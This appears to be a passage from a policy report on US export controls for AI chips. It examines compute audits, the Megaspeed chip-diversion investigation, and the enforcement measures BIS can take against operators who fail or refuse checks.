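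Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it actually reaches. If a customer runs 700 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

This total doesn't show whether the customer crossed the threshold in section 744.24, because the formula measures work done over time, while TPP measures capacity at a given moment. A customer with 1,400 H100s for 45 days has the same total as the customer with 700, but it has 22 million TPP, far above the limit, while the customer with 700 has 11 million and stays below it. A bill for the quarter's chip-hours is therefore not enough, and the auditor needs logs of when the provider assigned each chip and when it took the chip back.

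Quarterly totals are still useful for finding hidden customers, since every hour of every chip has to be accounted for. Imagine a site with 4,000 H100s. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, its chips have 8,640,000 hours between them:

| Use according to the operator | Chips | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysian bank | 1,000 | 2,160,000 |
| Singapore software company | 1,500 | 3,240,000 |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese developer | 700 | 1,512,000 |
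| Idle or under repair | 800 | 1,728,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 8,640,000 |

The figures add up, and the Chinese subsidiary is below the threshold. Suppose, though, that power meters show 500 of the 800 "idle" chips running at close to full load for most of the quarter. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the 500 chips would use as much as 350 kilowatts, which is easy to detect. The auditor would ask who had been using them. If the Chinese subsidiary had, its total was 1,200 chips and about 19 million TPP.

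Power data is useful here because the operator usually buys its electricity from someone else, so the auditor can compare the site's total with the utility's bills. However, the bills also include cooling and don't show how much power each of the data center's customers used.

The operator could instead assign the 500 chips to a fake customer. The hours and the power use would then match, and the auditor would have to notice that the customer had no real business or that someone else was paying its bills. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, each of which would see only a quarter of the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Even so, they give capacity audits only a medium rating.

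### What logs show without reading customers' data

Cloud customers don't want an auditor to read their code, training data or models, and the operator itself often can't. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud provider could not see which application a customer was running. Most of the evidence for a threshold check does not require that kind of access:

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
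| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip assignments | How many chips a customer had, and when | Who is behind the customer |
| Contracts and payments | Who signed and who paid | Whether that party is a front |
| Login records | The accounts and network addresses used | A user's real location, if the user hides it |
| Power use | Whether chips were busy or idle | What they were computing |
| Network traffic | How much data went in and out | Its content, or data that arrived on hard drives |
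| Visitor records | Who entered the building and what they brought | Work done entirely over the network |

Patterns in these records could help to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. A large training run tends to keep the same block of chips busy for weeks, while a service that answers the public's questions usually gets busier and quieter with the time of day. The patterns are much weaker evidence of whether the model being trained is a recommender or a language model.

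In the Malaysian case, records of network traffic would not have shown the 80 terabytes, because the engineers carried the data in on hard drives. The visitor records might have listed four people from Beijing with 60 hard drives, and the storage system would have recorded the arrival of a very large dataset. An auditor could have learned this without opening any files. But this data center had suggested a way to attract less scrutiny, so an auditor could not have assumed that its records were accurate.

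### The legality of earlier rentals

The November rule also revived an argument over whether data centers had been allowed to give Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS's assertions in the rule about these earlier arrangements are contestable. The 2009 opinion is the obvious reason to doubt them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley Rein's summary, states that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving customers remote access from places where exporting the chips would have required a license. The 90-day period is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the rentals were already illegal.

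BIS has a reasonable counterargument for some deployments. Its opinion covered providing computing power, not shipping the computers that provide it. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a license was already necessary to export advanced chips "for" companies based in China. Much depends on how broadly one reads "for". If a supplier knowingly shipped 2,400 chips to a building where one Chinese tenant would control every server for five years, BIS could argue that the tenant was the real recipient, regardless of the label used in the contract. The argument would be far less convincing for an ordinary cloud, where a Chinese customer might rent some chips one month and a Malaysian bank might rent them the next. An operator of such a cloud would have a good defense if it had relied on BIS's published opinion.

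The answer matters for chips that are still running. If the original shipment was illegal, an operator that knows this could be breaking the law just by using the chips, even if it has since dropped its Chinese customers.

### Proving knowledge

A violation of section 744.24 depends on what the supplier or operator knew, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. Knowledge is easiest to prove against the company that deals with the customer. In the Malaysian case, the messages in which the data center proposed a local entity would give an investigator strong evidence that it knew who the real customer was. BIS also now requires operators to check who owns their customers, so an operator that doesn't ask is in a worse position than before.

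It is much harder to prove what a chip supplier knew, because its servers may pass through several resellers before the Chinese developer signs a contract. The knowledge test applies at the time of each transaction, so a server builder that learns about the developer six months after a sale did not violate the rule with that sale. But it would have that knowledge when the data center ordered more servers.

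The best evidence is also likely to be in the operator's offices, where US investigators can't simply seize it. In the five countries where chips now need a license, BIS can partly avoid the problem by requiring a list of customers before it approves a shipment. The knowledge test matters more in countries where ordinary buyers need no license, and when an operator changes customers after the chips arrive.

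### The cost to hosts

Data centers in Southeast Asia serve Chinese customers partly because it is profitable. In January 2025, Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia and leased them to customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. The fund's managers had told Ooi to "move fast before the rules tighten up", evidently referring to US policy. Investors like Ooi now depend on the fund getting a license, staying below the threshold or finding other customers.

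If an operator rents 2,400 H100s to a Chinese developer at $2 per chip-hour, it earns about $42 million a year. Cutting the developer back to 758 chips would reduce that to about $13 million. The operator could rent the other 1,642 chips to someone else, so its real loss depends on demand from other countries. Some non-Chinese demand does exist. Huang and Lin mention a lease for 200 servers in Malaysia that was originally meant for an American cloud company, though a Beijing company took it over.

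After the 2025 report, a foreign ministry spokesman said China's government opposes "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". Host governments have to take that into account, and their own laws mostly don't forbid the rentals. The rule is milder than a ban, since BIS can grant licenses and small customers are unaffected. But an operator can't promise a large Chinese customer a five-year contract without knowing whether BIS will approve it.

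### Reach over chips already delivered

The rule treats an operator differently depending on when it got its chips and when it crossed the threshold:

| Situation | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| New chips for a data center that the supplier knows will be above the threshold | The supplier needs a license before shipping |
| Chips already delivered, and the data center first crosses the threshold after the rule took effect | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a license |
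| Chips already delivered, and the data center was above the threshold before publication | It must get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions" |

In the second case, BIS clearly claims authority over installed hardware, because a change in end use counts as an in-country transfer. An operator could object that its end use was "cloud computing" before and after the change. BIS has tried to prevent this objection by writing the change into the rule.

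The third case is more doubtful because an operator that has served the same Chinese developer since 2024 has made no obvious new transfer for BIS to license. That may be why BIS threatens such operators with future restrictions in the rule instead of declaring that they will be in violation after February 17. Oddly, an operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese customer for the first time in December 2026 needs a license immediately, while one that has rented out 2,400 for two years gets three months and a less definite threat.

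The threat is serious for an operator that wants to expand. BIS could refuse licenses for the operator's next chips, and it says foreign companies involved in evasion may also face temporary export prohibitions or be put on the Entity List. Being listed could cut an operator off from replacement parts as well as new servers. But an operator that has all the chips it needs, a stock of spare parts and a Chinese customer willing to pay well could decide to let the deadline pass.

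## The Megaspeed case: comparing chips bought with chips found

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS visited in June 2025, has gone through many of the checks described so far. Nvidia inspected its data centers, BIS questioned its chief executive, police in two countries investigated it, and journalists traced its imports. But nobody has published a comparison of the number of chips it bought with the number it still has. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no criminal charges against it are publicly known.

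### A new company with billions of dollars of chips

In 2023, Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed quickly bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions for aiding the Chinese military. In less than three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025).

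The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation, concluded that these data centers appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Its reporters visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. They also found a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. An empty office is a reason to look more closely at a buyer spending billions, though it proves little, because a cloud company needs computers more than office space.

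Remote service to Chinese customers was not necessarily illegal at the time. Megaspeed's ownership could matter more, because if the 2023 headquarters rule covered the company, unlicensed sales to it could have been illegal even if every chip is still in its rack.

Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China, according to Thairath. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025) relayed the Times report that Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China and that its chief executive, James Tan, lived in Shanghai. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that traces illicit networks, cites Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. None of this establishes that the company has a Chinese parent, but the reported location of its executives is a good reason to ask where its headquarters really is.

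### How the comparison works

Investigators can start with every chip a company imported and subtract those they can explain:

unexplained chips = imported − found at its sites − in storage or transit − lawfully resold, returned or scrapped.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has imported 50,000 chips. Inspectors count 30,000 in racks and 6,000 in boxes. The operator has papers for 2,000 that it sent back for repair and 4,000 that it sold to another Malaysian company. That leaves 8,000 chips for the operator to explain, though they may not be in China.

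The comparison is useful because smugglers rarely declare their shipments. C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Someone who takes undeclared chips out of Malaysia creates no such export record, so the only trace may be an import record for chips that can't be matched to a machine.

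The import figure can easily be wrong, though. A customs entry may give a dollar value or a number of servers instead of a number of chips. At $40,000 per chip, $4.8 billion buys 120,000 chips, while at $30,000 it buys 160,000, so a wrong guess about the price alone could create a gap of 40,000 chips. A server that enters Malaysia and later Indonesia can also be counted twice, and chips that arrive after an inspection will look missing if the analyst compares the inspection count with import data that includes them.

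Megaspeed's published totals have some of these problems. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), citing trade records, says Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion for the whole period since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. Both can be right only if Megaspeed bought very little before mid-2024. The EconoTimes value and GPU count are consistent with each other, since they imply about $34,000 to $35,000 per GPU, a plausible price if it includes the rest of the server.

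Investigators can also compare imports with a data center's power supply. If all 136,000 GPUs were H100s drawing 700 watts each, they would need about 95 megawatts at full load, before cooling and networking. Newer chips need more. If a company's known sites had only 50 megawatts, those sites could not run that many chips at full load. Investigators could not tell from the shortfall alone whether the remaining chips were in storage, in another building or in China.

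### What each check found

Nvidia says it inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and that all the chips were there, according to Thairath. It has also said it found no evidence of diversion. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on its visits, according to a summary in Ben's Bites, *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes a similar gap between the volume of Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its declared data centers. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that the chips had gone illegally to China.

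Nvidia and Bloomberg could both be right if they started from different lists. Megaspeed reportedly got many of its chips from Inspur's subsidiary, not directly from Nvidia. To use invented numbers, if Nvidia had a list of 60,000 chips and found all of them, it could truthfully report that they were all there even if Megaspeed had imported 100,000. Nvidia has not published its count, the dates of its visits, or whether its staff tested the machines or only looked at them.

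Some of the missing chips may not have been installed. According to Cotton's letter, US officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. A construction delay could explain that, although idle chips are a warning sign.

The BIS visit on June 24, 2025 produced no public count. BIS may have been unable to make one, because the Ministry of Home Affairs says companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market. If BIS officials visited only the Singapore premises, they could have questioned the chief executive, Alice Huang, and read records, but not counted servers in Malaysia.

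Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterward, according to a Bloomberg finding reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the average price above, that would be about 22,000 GPUs, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. The chips could have come from earlier orders or from resellers' stock, because a manufacturer's private list does not have the force of an export ban.

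These late imports could also explain part of the gap. If they arrived after Nvidia's last visit, thousands of chips could be in Megaspeed's racks but missing from Nvidia's count.

The most damaging account comes from Indonesia. In *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports that police searched the subsidiary's office in early 2026 at the FBI's request. A senior official said the police had found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. He also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

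All of this comes from one anonymous official, and the Indonesian police declined to comment. The report describes a search of the subsidiary's shared office, on the fifth floor of a Jakarta building. The subsidiary rents data center space in Cikarang, about 45 km away. Finding no GPUs would be alarming only if police had searched the data center, which was supposed to hold thousands. It is unclear whether they did, or how many chips they expected to find.

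A private jet could carry a small number of chips. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so a jet with two tonnes of cargo could carry about 15 servers, or 120 chips. Moving 20,000 chips that way would take more than 160 flights. Removing the chips from the servers could reduce the number of flights, but the account would still need support from flight and cargo records.

| Check or record | What it found | Source | What is missing |
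| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early purchases, from 2023 | About $2 billion | World Trade Scanner, from the New York Times | Number of chips |
| Purchases since 2023 | $4.6–4.8 billion, over 136,000 GPUs | EconoTimes | Serial numbers, split by country |
| Purchases, June 2024 to February 2026 | At least $4.8 billion | YAC News, from trade records | Number of chips |
| Nvidia's visits | All chips present | Nvidia, in Thairath | Number, dates, method |
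| Imports minus chips Nvidia saw | Tens of thousands | Bloomberg, in Ben's Bites | Exact figure, cutoff date |
| US officials in Malaysia | Chips in boxes | Cotton, from the New York Times | Number, later inspection |
| BIS visit, June 2025 | No published result | US and Singapore governments | Any count of chips |
| Imports after Nvidia's halt | $787 million | Bloomberg, in Stanciuc | Sellers, present location |
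| Indonesian search, early 2026 | Racks but no GPUs | One anonymous official, in Soeriaatmadja | Exact site, expected number |

The purchase figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. None of the rows gives an independent count of the chips Megaspeed has now.

### The American investigation

The US government published its account on November 17, 2026, in the *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE*. The Commerce Department says it opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. After the June visit, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

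The two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) points out that they did not say which reports were wrong. They also gave no figure for missing chips. Much of the rest of the statement concerns their record in other cases, including 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations. That record shows that prosecutors can bring such cases, but it is not evidence about Megaspeed.

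The government has been less open about its investigators' dealings with Nvidia. According to YAC News, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in 2025. Weeks later, someone in the department told investigators to get Kessler's approval before any contact with Nvidia. Investigators received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. In August, Teter emailed the investigators to say Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its investigation and then took it over.

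The Commerce Department has not said who gave the instruction or whether it slowed the case. A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to follow proper procedure and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

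An agency can have ordinary reasons to route contact with a large company through one senior official, such as avoiding contradictory requests. But Nvidia was a source of evidence in this case as well as a company that BIS regulates, and investigators may need to ask such a source follow-up questions quickly. The reported sequence justifies an internal review, but it does not show that Teter's call led to the instruction or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

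### The inquiries in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They suspected false declarations about server purchases and wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the BIS visit. By then, the two friendly governments had been investigating the same company in parallel for about four months.

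The American statement calls that visit an enforcement action and describes it as a check "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore treats the voluntary check and its own police interview that day as parts of separate investigations. The accounts differ mainly on how closely the two governments were working together.

On July 7, 2025, about two weeks after the visit, Singapore told the United States that it was having trouble getting Super Micro's records. The police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations, but they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to the country. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six have been in Singapore since it began.

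Malaysia opened an inquiry into whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (November 13, 2026). A day earlier, the trade minister had said there were no plans to investigate. BIS announced its remote access rule on November 16, too late to have caused Malaysia's reversal, although American officials may have pressed Malaysia in private.

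The same article reports that Singapore had charged another executive, a Chinese national, over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. This appears to be a separate case, because on November 12 the Ministry of Home Affairs said the Megaspeed investigation was still open and mentioned no charges against the company. The six people under investigation were all abroad, which makes it less likely that the executive was one of them.

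Singapore's earlier server-fraud charges do not name Megaspeed either. The companies charged are Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and Luxuriate Your Life, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). The police group A-Speed, whose name resembles Megaspeed's, with Aperia. The first arrests in that case followed a tip-off, not an American request, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. The cases may have common origins, since police began looking at several companies in February 2025, but the charges are not evidence that Megaspeed broke the law.

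### Megaspeed's audit and the Entity List

Megaspeed said in a statement on November 12, 2026, that it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls. The company has separately said that no verifiable evidence supports press reports about its business, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

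A census could resolve much of the uncertainty, provided the law firm starts with the sellers' records rather than Megaspeed's inventory. But the firm works for Megaspeed, which could keep an unfavorable result private. BIS would learn more if it received the serial numbers directly and sent its own officers to check some of them.

The Megaspeed case drew wide attention and prompted calls for tighter chip export rules.

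BIS then added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in a rule filed on November 23. It based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) emphasizes that BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion.

One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

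### Which failure mattered most

A conflict of interest is the hardest failure to establish. Nvidia had a financial reason to believe its customer, and it also reported that all the chips were present. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the records request, well before BIS imposed any public restriction. No public evidence shows that Nvidia's contact with Kessler protected Megaspeed.

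Divided jurisdiction made the case harder to investigate. The buyer was in Singapore, the servers were in Malaysia and Indonesia, and important sales records were in the United States. Singapore's police had trouble getting those records. Better cooperation might have resolved Singapore's case sooner, although the police would still have needed to find out where the servers were.

BIS had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List by November 10, 2026, 17 months after its visit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Officials may have worried that a listing would alert suspects during a criminal investigation, but that worry should have carried less weight after June 2025, when BIS had already interviewed the chief executive. BIS needed only a finding of risk to list the company, and an earlier listing could have stopped at least some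 of the $787 million in later imports.

The record suggests that the main failure was the lack of an inventory baseline, an agreed list of the chips Megaspeed had bought. The Commerce Department had to ask Nvidia for sales records at least four months after opening its investigation, and Megaspeed was only arranging a full count of its chips in November 2026. Without a baseline, no one could test Nvidia's report that nothing was missing or Bloomberg's report of a gap of tens of thousands of chips.

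Nvidia is setting up a national security team (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Its new monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds should help count the chips that are installed and connected, but the software cannot show how many chips a company bought. To establish that, BIS would need serial numbers from Nvidia, Inspur's subsidiary and every later reseller. If officials had had such a list in June 2025, they could have asked Megaspeed to produce particular machines and followed up on any it could not find.

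## Acting when a check fails or is refused

When inspectors can't account for a chip, BIS can respond with anything from a letter to a referral for prosecution. Avellar and Grunewald point out that checks only detect violations, so officials have to investigate a bad result and act on what they find. Most of the available measures block the operator's next shipment but leave the chips it has already installed running.

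### The responses, from mildest to harshest

US regulations set few deadlines for these decisions, so most of the times below are rough estimates.

| Response | Legal trigger | Usual time | Whom it binds | Chips already installed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for explanation | A discrepancy is enough | Days to weeks | The exporter or operator | No effect |
| Corrective action | A license condition or the operator's consent | Weeks to months | Whoever agrees to it | Whatever the operator agrees to do |
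| Unverified List | BIS can't complete a check, for reasons outside US control | Weeks to months | Suppliers of the listed company | Keep running |
| Suspending or revoking a license or VEU status | No violation needed | Same day if urgent | The license holder, or all suppliers using the VEU status | Keep running |
| Temporary denial order | An "imminent" violation | Days | The named company, related companies and anyone dealing with them | Using them can become illegal |
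| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | Weeks to many months | Suppliers of the listed company | Keep running, with fewer legal sources of parts |
| Civil penalty | A violation | Often years | The company penalized | Keep running |
| Criminal charges | A willful violation | Years, especially with extradition | The accused | Keep running unless local authorities seize them |

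A satisfactory answer to the first letter can end the matter. Otherwise, the operator may agree to corrective action, such as recounting its chips or returning them to the declared site. Corrective action is the only mild response that can change what happens to chips already installed, and the operator would agree to it mainly because it wants more chips.

The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy and reliability BIS couldn't confirm. A company can be listed because it can't show what happened to controlled goods, according to *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations. Sellers can't use license exceptions to supply a listed company. If the goods need no license, the seller must first get a signed statement about their use.

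AI chips for Malaysian operators already need a license, so listing an operator would add little control over its chip orders. But the operator also buys ordinary equipment that needs no license, and the statement required for those purchases includes a promise to cooperate with checks on controlled goods from the past five years. BIS could use this promise to inspect chips that arrived before the November 2026 rule.

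BIS can suspend or revoke a license even if nobody has broken the rules. A 2011 rule, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, clarified that it can do so to protect a foreign policy interest. Licenses generally last four years, so early revocation can cancel a long series of deliveries. BIS can also order the return or unloading of a shipment already on its way. It has similar discretion over validated end-user (VEU) status.

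A temporary denial order cuts a company off from US goods before anyone has proved a violation. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, a violation is "imminent" if it is about to happen or if the company's conduct makes it likely, for example because an earlier violation was deliberate and covert. An order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it repeatedly, for up to a year at a time if apparent violations continue. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), BIS can also extend the order to companies related by ownership, control or affiliation, so an operator can't simply order through a sister company.

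Denial orders come closest to a legal ban on running the chips, because their standard terms cover using and servicing US-controlled goods as well as buying them. But such a ban is hard to enforce abroad. In March 2008, BIS denied export privileges to Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, for 180 days, and it was still renewing the order in 2024 because of what it called "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations". A data center operator protected by its government could defy an order for just as long, though it would have more trouble getting parts.

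To add a company to the Entity List, BIS needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the company poses a significant risk. Since 2008, its examples of such risk have included denying inspectors access and giving them false information, according to a notice published by the US government's publishing office. Listing can be slow, and Megaspeed was listed 17 months after BIS visited it. BIS can also privately tell a supplier that it needs a license to sell to a particular company. This could be quicker, but other suppliers would not know about it.

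The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Collecting it is hard if the operator has no assets in the United States. But for up to a year, BIS can make payment a condition of granting or keeping a license, according to Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an older copy of the regulations. This works only on an operator that still wants American goods.

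The same act allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so evidence that a suspect abroad lied about the end user is more useful to prosecutors than evidence of a breach of US export rules alone. Singapore, for example, prosecutes such lies as fraud. Until a government arrests the suspect, an indictment mainly limits where they can safely travel.

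None of these measures switches off a chip, since no AI chip on the market is publicly known to need renewed US permission to keep working.

### False alarms and the right to answer

Many failed checks have innocent causes, such as lost repair papers or mistyped serial numbers. In BIS's checks relating to Russia and Belarus, inspectors failed to reach a conclusion more often than they found signs of a violation.

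False alarms can make up a large share of failures even if the check is quite accurate. Suppose BIS checks 200 data centers, 10 of which have diverted chips. The check catches nine of those 10 but also fails 5% of the 190 honest sites, or about 10 of them, so roughly half of the failures are false alarms. If BIS checks the failed sites again using equally accurate but independent records, about eight diverters and, on average, fewer than one honest site will fail a second time. BIS therefore has good reason to repeat a check before publishing a company's name.

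Even a short pause is costly for an honest operator. If BIS holds up 5,000 chips for 30 days, and each would have rented for $2 an hour, the operator loses up to $7.2 million in revenue.

An operator's right to respond depends on the measure taken against it. A company on the Unverified List can send BIS written evidence, and a Deputy Assistant Secretary makes the final decision. BIS can also remove the company from the list after completing the check.

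A company under a temporary denial order can appeal to an administrative law judge at any time. BIS has seven days to reply, and the judge must make a recommendation within 10 working days of the appeal. The head of BIS then has five working days to decide. The order remains in force during this process, which takes about three weeks in all. To oppose a renewal, the company must normally file at least seven days before the order expires, and it can ask for a hearing.

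According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the interagency committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it. A mistaken listing could therefore last a long time, so it makes sense to begin with steps that BIS can easily reverse, such as pausing a shipment while the operator answers.

### When the host government blocks the check

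An operator may be willing to admit inspectors while its government is not. On October 7, 2022, BIS adopted a policy for this situation, mainly in response to China. Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement, set out the policy in a memo, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reports. It has two stages:

1. If the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
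2. If BIS still can't complete the check within 60 days of the listing, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down* notes that these deadlines start the listing process, so the listings can come later. For example, if BIS requests a visit on January 10, it can start the first listing process on March 11. If it then lists the company on April 1, the second deadline is May 31, almost five months after the request.

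This is slow for AI chips, since smugglers can move thousands of them in a few weeks, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. BIS can pause the operator's licenses before the deadlines pass, and it would be wise to do so as soon as a government stalls.

The policy can punish a company for something it did not do. BIS changed its regulations on the same day to state that a company may pose a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control", including its government's refusal to cooperate. BIS reasons that it can't tell whether goods are safe if it can't see them. That is a sensible reason to stop further shipments, but it is weak evidence that the company has diverted the goods it already has. An honest company still has a way off the Unverified List, because BIS can accept another form of verification when a host government blocks the usual check.

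BIS first applied the policy to China. On October 7, it added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and ShanghaiTech University, and removed nine that it had been able to verify. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second 60-day period for companies already on the list began that day, so it ended on December 6.

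In December, BIS removed another 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them, as *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports. At the same time, it added dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, though companies can be listed for reasons other than a blocked check. The removals suggest that the deadlines helped BIS get checks done. China had a reason to allow them because its companies still wanted American goods.

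BIS still uses the Unverified List. In 2025, it added 18 people and companies to it, according to a later BIS notice also titled *Revisions to the Unverified List*.

### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

The 2022 policy penalizes individual companies for their government's conduct. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. People and companies involved could face Entity List designations or temporary export prohibitions.

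Listing is the most credible threat because it does the United States little harm and BIS has already used it, most recently against Megaspeed.

The United States can also credibly threaten countries that don't yet face a license requirement, because the Commerce Secretary can extend the five-country requirement to them. For Malaysia and the other four countries already covered, BIS can threaten to refuse more licenses or take longer to grant them. Carrying out either threat would reduce American chip makers' sales and hurt honest operators more than smugglers who already have their chips.

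If BIS lowered the UAE's status by returning it to the group it left in July 2026, Emirati buyers could lose easier access to other controlled goods as well as chips. BIS justified the promotion by citing the UAE's military cooperation, so demoting it over a few thousand missing chips would be awkward. The threat of demotion is probably more credible against a country the United States depends on less.

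Import restrictions could do the most damage, and they are the least credible threat. They could hurt Malaysian factories that have nothing to do with AI, as well as the American companies that buy from them. Malaysia and Thailand are part of complex electronics supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), which also reports that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion with the rule. Without such evidence, a government accused of tolerating evasion can't easily tell what it must fix, and other countries may see the penalty as ordinary trade pressure.

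The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which could make the threats more credible because they have backing outside BIS. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must still find the evasion, and its enforcement staff are already overstretched.

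Washington also has less leverage over a host government that has already lost data center investment, because that government has less reason to protect its access to chips. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the region's governments as having to choose between American and Chinese technology, and heavy penalties could push some toward China.

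Publicity may be enough to get a country to act if it depends on its reputation. Ang reports that, after the rule, a Singapore government spokesperson said the country takes its international reputation seriously. BIS could give such a government evidence about a suspect company and a deadline to act, and impose the trade penalties only if it refuses.

### An illustration: 800 missing chips

In a hypothetical case, an operator in Johor has received 10,000 chips under a US license and has a license for 5,000 more. BIS officers visit with Nvidia's list of the chips' serial numbers and find only 9,200 of them. The missing 800, at $40,000 each, are worth $32 million. Ordinary failures are unlikely to explain the loss, because a site this size might replace about 45 chips a year and would take almost 18 years to replace 800.

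BIS asks for an explanation and suspends the license for the next 5,000 chips. It doesn't yet know whether anyone has broken the law.

| Chips on the original list | Visit | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the operator's racks | 9,200 | 9,200 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| At a repair center | – | 300 | – | – |
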